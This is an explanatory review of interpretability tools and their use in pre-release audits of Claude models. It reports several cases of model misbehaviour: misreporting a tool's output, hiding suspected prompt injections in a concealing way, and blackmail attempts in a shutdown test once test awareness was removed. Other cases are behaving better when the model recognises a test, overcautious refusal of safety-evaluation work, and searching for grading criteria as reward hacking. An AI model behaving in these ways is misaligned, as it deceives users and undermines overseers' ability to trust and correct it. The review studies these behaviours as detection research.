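Draye and colleagues believe that theirs is the first open code to train a cross-layer transcoder on a model of this size, which is doubtful because their own paper describes earlier code from the research group EleutherAI for training such dictionaries at scale. The 2025 joint review by Lindsey and colleagues had also already reported results for cross-layer transcoders on the same Llama model. Draye and colleagues do add a single package that covers every step, which matters to a small group without engineers to connect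 four separate tools.

### Sharing a graph

Neuronpedia lets people trace circuits without writing code. A visitor types in a prompt, and the site computes the graph and shows a machine-written label for each feature. According to Hanna and colleagues, it offers graphs for Gemma 2 and Qwen-3 4B. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it could also trace Gemma 3.

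The URL of an annotated graph contains the pinned features, the labels and the groupings. A reader who doubts a claim can open the graph, read the texts that activate a feature, and decide whether the label is fair. They can then reword the prompt and run it again.

By the time of the joint review, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site, a count that reflects interest more than findings. Draye and colleagues wrote in 2026 that few published studies had applied cross-layer transcoders. They named two, one on how GPT-2 compares numbers and one on how models handle several languages.

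### Checking a graph against a known answer

Researchers tracing Haiku can test whether a proposed mechanism matters, but they have no independent account of the whole mechanism to compare it with. Such accounts exist for some tasks on small models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used one in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and tested them on a task that Michael Hanna and two colleagues had analysed by other methods in 2023. The model relies heavily on its MLPs for this task, so the task should suit cross-layer transcoders.

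For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Lindsey and colleagues recount that the dictionary produced interpretable features that contributed to the answer. One was active only when the starting year ended in a number near 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year. One promoted even numbers after odd years, which does not help with the task.

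This differs somewhat from the 2023 analysis, especially because some features respond to such narrow ranges of years. Lindsey and colleagues think this probably comes from training the dictionary to keep few features active. Someone who had only the graph could easily have mistaken the narrowness for a property of GPT-2.

Addition shows a similar problem. Kantamneni and colleagues present evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show no helix, only features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. According to the joint review, training rewards a dictionary for preserving information but not its geometry, so the dictionary can "shatter" a smooth structure into pieces. The graph of Haiku adding 36 and 59 came from the same kind of dictionary, so it may be right about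 which partial results Haiku combines but still misrepresent how Haiku computes them.

Open weights also let researchers build test cases with known answers. They can fine-tune a model to keep a secret or pursue a hidden goal, then ask a second team to find it. Lindsey and colleagues propose a benchmark of such models, with hidden content ranging from a single word to a goal as complex as the one Marks and colleagues gave Haiku. They also suggest measuring the time from noticing an odd behaviour to validating an explanation. With enough planted goals, researchers could use such a benchmark to estimate how often circuit tracing misses one.

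Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training, though. McDougall and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Minder and others titled "Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences". If most planted goals leave such traces, the benchmark would measure how often a tool misses easy targets, and the miss rate for naturally arising goals could be much higher.

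### Cheap enough for controls

When a dictionary takes hours to train, a researcher can train dozens and vary one thing at a time. For the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues trained many dictionary designs with roughly equal parameter counts on GPT-2 and scored them on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones, so their advantage is not due only to size. They also found that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse, which is encouraging for tracing the larger Gemma models.

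One of their experiments tested whether a more accurate replacement model gives a better graph. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 dictionary to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. A dictionary can therefore imitate the model's output better while leaving more of the computation to error nodes. Draye and colleagues later tried training on the replacement score directly, and got unstable and noisy results. A company would want to know this before spending a great deal on one dictionary.

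Researchers can also test whether their measures reflect what a model has learned. Hanna and colleagues note that there is no settled way to evaluate interpretations of features, and the work they cite includes a 2025 paper by Heap and others, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". A randomly initialised transformer has learned nothing, so if its features look interpretable, interpretable features alone are weak evidence that a dictionary has found what a trained model learned.

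The experiments on skip connections cast some doubt on the claim that flaws show at any size. A skip connection is a linear shortcut from an MLP's input to its output, so the features don't have to represent the part of the MLP's behaviour that is already linear. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that the shortcut reduced reconstruction error but mostly lowered replacement scores, and they suspect that it passes on errors from earlier layers. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model it helped overall. McDougall and colleagues found that it helped on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but they used a different measure, the number of features needed to account for most of a graph's influence.

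Here the answer differed between small models, and perhaps with the choice of measure. A researcher can't assume that a result on GPT-2 holds for Llama, let alone for a production model. The shattering of geometry is a flaw more likely to carry over, because it follows from the training objective.

### Evaluation, replication, new designs and teaching

Evaluation and replication are the work that outsiders seem best placed to do, since a company has little commercial reason to repeat a rival's paper. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe several such projects:

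- David Chanin released a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features, on which researchers can compare a dictionary's output with the truth. He has used it to score five sparse autoencoder designs.
- Zach Goldfine, who was learning the field from an online course, built software for repeating interpretability papers on different models. He used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts in six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.
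- Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to interpret individual weights in a small model from OpenAI whose weights are mostly zero. They aim to write, for each weight, a short program that predicts when it matters.

The division of labour between companies that trace circuits and academics who check the results is not strict, however. Researchers at competing companies co-wrote the joint review, which contains the most careful comparison of dictionary designs. Competitors are unlikely to give each other access to their production models, but they can all work on GPT-2, so small open models are useful to company researchers for the same reason they are useful to academics.

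Outsiders also bring questions that a company would be unlikely to ask. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how the 1-billion-parameter Llama model reads sentence fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. They found features that mark the ends of clauses, and altering them changed how the model continued the fragment. That result is useful to linguists even if it never helps anyone audit a product. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to images, with transcoders trained for the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes graphs from Neuronpedia and groups their features automatically to reduce manual work.

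Researchers disagree about whether outsiders should also design new dictionaries. Hanna and colleagues offer circuit-tracer as a testbed for them, and Draye and colleagues want designs that need less computing and memory. McDougall, Conmy, Neel Nanda and their co-authors are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and would prefer large-scale circuit analysis and practical uses such as debugging strange behaviour. In the joint review, Jack Lindsey, Nanda and Tom McGrath argue more broadly that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions, and that the field should spend more of its effort using them.

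If that is right, the comparative advantage of small models shrinks, because practical questions tend to concern the models people use. The best counterexample comes from OpenMOSS, an open research group. Frozen attention is one of the method's worst blind spots, and OpenMOSS has trained dictionaries that replace attention as well as the MLPs. Since April 2026, Neuronpedia has let anyone draw graphs with these dictionaries for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, including one for the Dallas prompt. For each attention feature, the site lists the pairs of features that make one position attend to another. Users can therefore check on a small model how much replacing attention adds.

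Teaching also happens outside universities. Neuronpedia hosts "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", a video course presented by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. But students need a model they can run themselves, which has to be open and fairly small.

### What small models can't provide

The biggest limitation of small models is that they may not do what a researcher wants to explain. Lindsey and colleagues write that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. "Latent Planning Emerges with Scale", Hanna and Ameisen's study of open models, links planning to model size, and a model too small to plan has no plan to trace.

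Some of this gap exists because researchers haven't yet done the work. In late 2025, Hanna and colleagues pointed out that nobody had used circuits to study refusals, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning systematically, and that there were only case studies, mainly of Haiku. The chat versions of Gemma 3 do refuse requests, and DeepMind released dictionaries for Gemma 3 partly for this kind of work. A study of a thousand refusals in Gemma could show how often the same mechanism recurs.

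Outsiders also depend on companies for models and dictionaries. Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI made the models in the table. Gemma Scope 2 required storing about 110 petabytes of data. The academic CLT-Forge team has so far shown results for models of up to about a billion parameters. If Google stopped publishing dictionaries, a university group would struggle to produce a successor for a 27-billion-parameter model.

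### Access to larger models

Shared computing solves part of the problem. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project of the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open models and lets researchers inspect and change their internal calculations remotely. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois (NDIF, *The Fabric*). Its models include Llama 3.1 405B (NDIF, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*), which is fifteen times the size of the largest Gemma 3 model.

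Running a 405-billion-parameter model on a shared machine suits experiments that need only a few activations, such as training a probe or changing the model's internal state to see how its answer changes. Circuit tracing also needs a dictionary, and the list for circuit-tracer has none for models above 27 billion parameters. Training one for the 405-billion model would use the shared machine much more heavily than an occasional experiment does.

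Hanna and colleagues planned to connect circuit-tracer to NDIF so that people without their own hardware could compute graphs there. Chanin and colleagues report that circuit-tracer can now use NDIF's software to work with any model in the widely used Transformers collection that has trained transcoders.

NDIF hosts only open models, so for Claude or ChatGPT outsiders still need the developer's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. How useful this is for circuit tracing depends on what the evaluators may touch:

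- With access only to the model's answers, they could run behavioural tests but could not trace anything.
- With access to activations, they could train probes and check specific suspicions.
- With access to the company's dictionaries and the model's weights, they could draw their own graphs. They would still depend on the company's choices, because the training data affects which features a dictionary contains, as Anthropic found with refusal.
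- With permission and computing power to train their own dictionary, they could check the company's graphs independently.

An evaluator who gets the company's dictionaries but can't train new ones could still test them by asking the company to plant a hidden goal in a copy of the model, then using the dictionaries to look for it. Outside researchers can develop and practise that test on small open models before any company gives them access to its model.

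## The case for cheaper ways of reading a frontier model

An evaluator who works inside a company may get access to a model's activations but not to a dictionary. If simpler methods can answer most of an auditor's questions from the activations alone, a company has little reason to train a cross-layer transcoder for every flagship, and circuit tracing will stay a niche tool. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a similar argument since 2025. Even Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, has since published two cheaper methods, and its researchers co-wrote the main paper on another.

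These are still white-box methods, meaning that they need the model's internal values.

### Linear probes

A linear probe answers one yes-or-no question about an activation. A researcher collects examples with labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, runs them through the model, and records the residual stream $h$ at one layer. Training then finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ for which

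$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 on harmful requests and close to 0 on harmless ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After that, each question costs one dot product per token, which is cheap enough to run on every conversation.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to detect harmful intent in prompts. They used about 4,000 training prompts. Some were harmful requests inside a jailbreak, and some only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous text. On other datasets, with jailbreaks it had not seen, the probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

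The researcher has to know what to look for, though, and find examples that differ only in that respect. In an early version of the dataset, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a question mark was enough to separate the two groups. A commenter on the post, recalling experiments from 2023, said that probe directions classify well but work badly for steering or ablating a model, and that the difference between the two groups' average activations works better. An auditor who wants to test a concept's effect after detecting it may therefore need a different direction from the one the probe found.

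### SAE features and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance, since a researcher can run any prompt and read the list of active features. Training one on a single layer also takes much less compute than training a cross-layer transcoder.

Smith and colleagues found that probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They had expected the reverse, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up accidental patterns. A probe on a single feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE had also discarded relevant information, since a probe trained on its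 reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations.

The team then announced that it would put less into basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing result alone would not have made them change course, but other groups had found similar disappointments in steering models and removing knowledge from them. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple baselines.

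Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result on probing. They found that simple methods also matched SAEs at spotting flaws in datasets, the one use for which Smith and colleagues had found SAEs helpful. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled by promising SAE results that disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline. Their study and that of Smith and colleagues are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

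Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, writing that these are "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be". That judgement would cover circuit tracing, but their experiments tested only SAEs. A dictionary that detects harmful intent poorly may still be useful for following a computation. The team still kept dictionaries for investigating strange behaviour, and Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

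One reply to the post questioned whether the test was fair. A probe learns the concept that human labels define, while an SAE looks for concepts the model uses, and the model's version of "harmful intent" may differ slightly from the labellers'. The commenter suggested a test that would favour neither method, such as predicting from part of a prompt whether the model will refuse.

Sam Marks of Anthropic objected on other grounds. He agreed that anyone hoping for a complete and accurate account of a model should be disappointed, but thought a vague, approximate understanding was already valuable. He also thought interpretability matters most where nobody can collect the data a probe needs. For example, a model might give the answer it computes to be correct or the answer it predicts the human will think is correct. These are usually the same, so labelled examples that separate them are hard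 to find.

Marks had used SAE features to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without labelled data about gender. He conceded that deleting some words from the text also worked well on that task, which made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder ones. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

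By late 2025 the change at Google DeepMind was broader. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and to design new ones only after those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

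Critics dispute the standard as well as the results. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability against simple baselines favors methods that beat the baseline, whether or not they add understanding. These are stronger reasons to fund research on circuits than for a company to rely on circuits in next month's audit.

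### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The prompt for the oracle contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h$, scaled to the same length:

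$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

The tests were much harder than the training. In one, 20 versions of Gemma had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box alternative. When models followed hidden instructions in an encoded form, the gap was smaller, with the oracle scoring 59% and the alternative 52%. Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three, although their training included no activations from fine-tuned models. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues trained a new dictionary for their hidden-goal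 variant of Haiku.

Training an oracle took 10 hours on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on a 9-billion-parameter model would take nearly 400 times the 10-hour figure. Newer recipes for training oracles remain small. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training an oracle for a 27-billion-parameter model on 288,000 examples, using activations from every layer.

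Activation oracles are unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues found that they often give wrong answers, and that they answer even when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) adds that answers can be vague, and that an oracle may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that. An auditor could get the same information from the transcript. The paper's improved training made oracles more pleasant to use, but only marginally more capable.

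An oracle's failure to mention something is not good evidence that it is absent from the activation either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that its oracles' stated confidence tended to be too high.

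Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant to check the description automatically. *Natural language autoencoders produce unsupervised explanations of LLM activations* describes how one model turns an activation into text and a second model is used to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both are trained with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. In the paper's auditing benchmark, AI agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data.

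However, a good reconstruction does not guarantee that every sentence in the description is true, because a description can include an invented detail and still give the second model enough information to recover the activation.

### The J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids training a second model. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change the final layer at that position and every later one. They then average over positions and over a thousand prompts:

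$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to score output tokens, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt. Each vocabulary token has a direction at each layer, and the J-space consists of the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

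For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was using it, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

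Gurnee and colleagues also found planned rhymes, an English "big" as an intermediate step toward a Chinese answer, and traces of the hidden goal in the model that Marks and colleagues had built. Lindsey and colleagues had found close counterparts of all three in Haiku using attribution graphs. Finding them in larger models without a dictionary is significant. But the graphs came first, so the researchers knew what to look for. In the hidden-goal test, they counted appearances of "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, most of which were ordinary terms such as "assistant" and "chat". An auditor who didn't already suspect the goal might have overlooked those two words.

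Outsiders can try the lens too. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### The methods compared

| Method | What someone must train | Cost per question | Kind of answer | Known failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | A small classifier for each concept | One dot product per token, after collecting labels | A score for one chosen concept | Accidental patterns in the data; detects information the model may not use |
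| SAE at one layer | A dictionary for that layer | One encoder pass, then reading feature labels | A list of active features | Missing or badly divided concepts; lost information |
| Activation oracle | A fine-tuned copy of the model | One generated answer | Free text in reply to a question | Wrong guesses, overconfidence, blind spots |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models | One generated description per activation | Free text, with no question needed | Invented details |
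| J-lens | Nothing; one matrix per layer computed from 1,000 prompts | One matrix multiplication per layer | A ranked list of single tokens | Concepts without a one-token name; computation outside the J-space |
| Attribution graph | Transcoders for every MLP layer | Seconds to minutes of computing on small models, then hours of reading | A proposed chain of causes for one output | Error nodes; unexplained attention |

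### Whether an auditor needs the cause

Probes, oracles and lenses show what a model represents, while an attribution graph is a hypothesis about what caused an output. A model can represent something without using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the J-lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage or checking it for a switch of language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it named the wrong language and chose Victor Hugo over García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

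The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it used a character count to break its lines in roughly the right place. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and exchanging the numbers there for larger ones did not change the line breaks.

For monitoring, it may not matter much whether a representation affected the model's answer. A developer scanning millions of conversations has to choose which ones a person should read, and a representation of fraud is a good reason to read one either way. For instance, the word "secret" appeared in the J-lens when Opus 4.6 silently replaced a wrong tool result. Causation matters more when a developer wants to draw a conclusion about the model, such as whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test.

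Intervention can often identify a cause without an attribution graph. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that learns from company email that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early on. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one, because the model still did not attempt blackmail in the great majority of runs.

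Circuit tracing depends on the same kind of test, and a researcher could have tried the Sacramento swap without building the Dallas graph. On this view, the graph is only a source of hypotheses, which the other methods can supply using far fewer resources.

However, a graph can suggest how much other causes contributed, while removing a concept shows only that the concept made a difference. In the soup example from the hidden-goal study, suppressing the goal's features was enough to remove the chocolate, and only the graph pointed to a general recipe habit as the larger cause. The graph's proportions could be wrong, but it gave the researchers a reason to look for a second cause.

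A graph also helps when nobody knows what to ablate. Dictionary features do not have to correspond to single words, so a graph might include a character count that the J-lens misses. A graph can also show what fed into a concept, whereas Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out what puts a concept into the J-space. An auditor can sometimes find this out with less work by changing the prompt, as with the cosine question.

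The comparisons so far don't show how often an audit needs an attribution graph. Karvonen and colleagues name SAEs, steering and an older lens among the white-box competitors to their oracles, but not attribution graphs.

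## What tracing contributed to pre-release audits

Anthropic used attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. The audit therefore shows what researchers use graphs for when they also have the other two methods, which take fewer resources. The results are in the *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published with the model to report its abilities and safety tests.

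One graph changed Anthropic's explanation of a worrying behaviour, and another supported an explanation for which Anthropic had other evidence. There is no sign that either affected the decision to release Opus 4.6. Anthropic found problems with the model, including that it was better than its predecessor at concealing sabotage, but writes that none was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

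Anthropic built the graphs from weakly causal crosscoders but does not specify which snapshot of the model it traced. Snapshots are copies of the model saved during training, and a mechanism in an early one may be gone by release. According to the card, results refer to the final snapshot unless marked otherwise, although some examples of behaviour come from earlier ones. Anthropic trained its SAE on a snapshot from partway through fine-tuning and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It reports no such check for the crosscoders.

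### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's automated audits, in which an AI system puts the model through invented situations, showed that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes claimed that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, the researchers gave the model a maths problem whose answer was 491 and a tool that returned 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491.

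The user gets the right answer here, but also a false account of what the tool did. If an agent misreported the output of a failing program in the same way, its user would not learn that the program was broken.

The researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception, so they considered whether the model was misreporting the tool's result in order to deceive. They then computed an attribution graph for the answer and found two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's result, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active. The other attended to the user's message, where a feature for "ends in 91" was active because the model had already worked out the answer while reading the description of the program. The second mechanism determined what the model reported. Anthropic calls this a more benign explanation, since the number came from an earlier calculation rather than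 a plan to mislead.

However, several deception features were still active on the tokens after the model had written the corrected answer. The oracle, applied to the token after "491", described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation in the user's place, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model inserted the number because of its earlier calculation, and only afterwards represented its own report as misleading. They have no evidence that the habit spreads to other kinds of deception, but consider that possibility a theoretical concern.

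The graph mainly helped establish when the model computed the number 491. The model must have computed it itself, because the tool never returned it. It could have done so before the tool returned a result, or afterwards and hidden the discrepancy. A list of active features can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show which earlier token supplied the digits.

The evidence for the graph is weaker than the evidence for the best Haiku findings. Anthropic publishes a simplified diagram without a replacement or completeness score, so a reader can't tell how much of the influence passed through error nodes. It also reports no perturbation test. An obvious test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the user's message and see whether the model then reports 492. The oracle's description and the sampled replies both concern what happened after the model wrote the number, so only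 the graph supports the claim about where the number came from.

Even if the graph is right, it explains the number better than it explains the false statement. The model could have reported 492 and added that it believed the answer was 491. Competition between two numbers may explain which digits follow a phrase like "the tool returned", but not why the model failed to correct itself once the deception features were active. That failure also matters for honest reporting, and Anthropic did not trace it.

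### The same behaviour without a graph

Anthropic had investigated a similar case a few months earlier, using features and the model's continuations of the transcript. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, an early snapshot of the model searched the web during an audit and received invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and told the user that interpretability research was progressing.

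Anthropic examined this with an SAE of about 3 million features at a middle layer. A feature for prompt injection (text that someone plants in a model's input to take control of it) was active on the search results. Just before the answer, a feature for ignoring prompt injections became active. Features for "holding back one's true thoughts" and for fake explanations were also active.

From this, Anthropic inferred that the model had recognised the search results as an attack, and that this "may have been" why it didn't mention them. The features weren't enough evidence for a firmer claim. The researchers also had the model write analyses of the transcript. Most of these described the results as an attack, and 12 of 30 raised the possibility that the reply was uncooperative or deceptive. On Opus 4.6, the graph let the researchers identify the two competing sources of the answer.

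Anthropic also monitored the same features on a random subset of training transcripts, and in a number of them found the model ignoring suspected injections and representing this as concealment. Much of Anthropic's training against prompt injection was meant to teach the model to leave suspected injections unmentioned, but not to treat this as hiding something from the user. A graph of one answer would not have shown that the problem went beyond that answer.

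### A wrong answer learned in training

The second graph in the Opus 4.6 card concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer but kept writing another. In one transcript, it repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 square centimetres, wrote 48, noticed the mistake and wrote 48 again, eventually giving 48 as its final answer. The correct answer was 24, but training had rewarded the model for 48 because the problem was mislabelled.

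Starting from the output "48", Anthropic traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An oracle applied to a token in the problem statement also gave 48 as the standard answer. Both results are evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The faulty label had already suggested this, and the oracle found the memorised number from a single activation. The graph added a link from the memorised number to the output.

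Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners, broadened that explanation. Mythos Preview also thrashed on things like variable names in code, so Anthropic now suspects that memorised sequences in general, not only mislabelled answers, can cause thrashing. The graph may still be right about the triangle, but it covers only one output. The evidence of a more general cause came from a wider look at training transcripts.

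### Nine investigations, two graphs

The Opus 4.6 card contains nine investigations of the model's internals across its case studies, experiments on evaluation awareness, comparison of training snapshots and welfare assessment, counting the steering experiments as one. Evaluation awareness means that the model represents its situation as a test.

| Investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attribution graph | SAE features | Activation oracle |
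| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreported tool results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected switches of language | – | Yes | Yes |
| Recall of a fictional scenario from published research | – | – | Yes |
| Suspicion of being in a test during training | – | Yes | – |
| Refusal to help with safety research | – | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | – | – | Yes |
| Changes in features during fine-tuning | – | Yes | – |
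| Answer thrashing | Yes | – | Yes |
| Emotion-related features when reasoning goes badly | – | Yes | – |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | **6** |

Both graphs explain why the model wrote a particular number, a question suited to a method that traces one output token at a time. The count is weak evidence of how useful each method is, since the investigations differ in size and importance. But it shows that Anthropic answered most of its questions without graphs, even though it had the crosscoders and the expertise.

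One of those questions was again whether the model was being deceptive. A user asked Opus 4.6 for code to disguise test prompts so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 refused, partly saying that this would undermine safety evaluations. That reason was confusing because the task was meant to improve evaluations, and the researchers worried that the model was using it as a cover story.

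Anthropic found features for harmful, illegal and deceptive behaviour active on the user's request, before the model began its reply. Where the model gave its odd reason, Anthropic found no concealment features beyond those already active on the request. It concluded that the model refused because it represented the task as harmful. Anthropic answered the question here from the order in which the features became active, as it had from the graph in the 492 case. The evidence is weaker here, because a missing concealment feature may only mean that the SAE never learned one.

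Oracles and features also worked well on language switching. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. At the word "next", the oracle's output already referred to Russian, and a feature for Russia became active. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the oracle's outputs indicated that the model represented the language long before writing in it.

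A steering experiment did the most to qualify the audit's conclusions. Anthropic recorded Opus 4.6's activations on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set from the other to get directions for evaluation awareness. When the researchers suppressed one of these directions during the automated audits, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Random directions had much smaller effects. Anthropic infers that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than it was in tests. It also raises the more reassuring possibility that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would do so in real use too.

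That result bears on the reliability of the whole audit, while the 492 graph concerns one habit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported related evidence from behaviour alone. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked each model to pick the test from a pair of conversations, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

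### The Mythos Preview audit

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card has about 30 pages on the model's internals. Its list of recurring methods has SAE features, steering, vectors for emotions and character traits, and activation oracles (which Anthropic now calls activation verbalizers), but not attribution graphs. The researchers applied the listed methods to several early versions of the model. Anthropic doesn't explain why graphs are missing, and it has released newer models since, so the list is weak evidence about its current practice.

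In some cases, Anthropic estimated how strongly each SAE feature influenced an output. This calculation is the closest the audits came to an attribution graph. It resembles the last step of one, and it can identify a feature that matters but not what activated that feature.

Part of the work was monitoring during training. Anthropic selected features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task) and sampled training transcripts in which any of these features was unusually active. Claude then grouped the transcripts, and people read the most concerning ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score.

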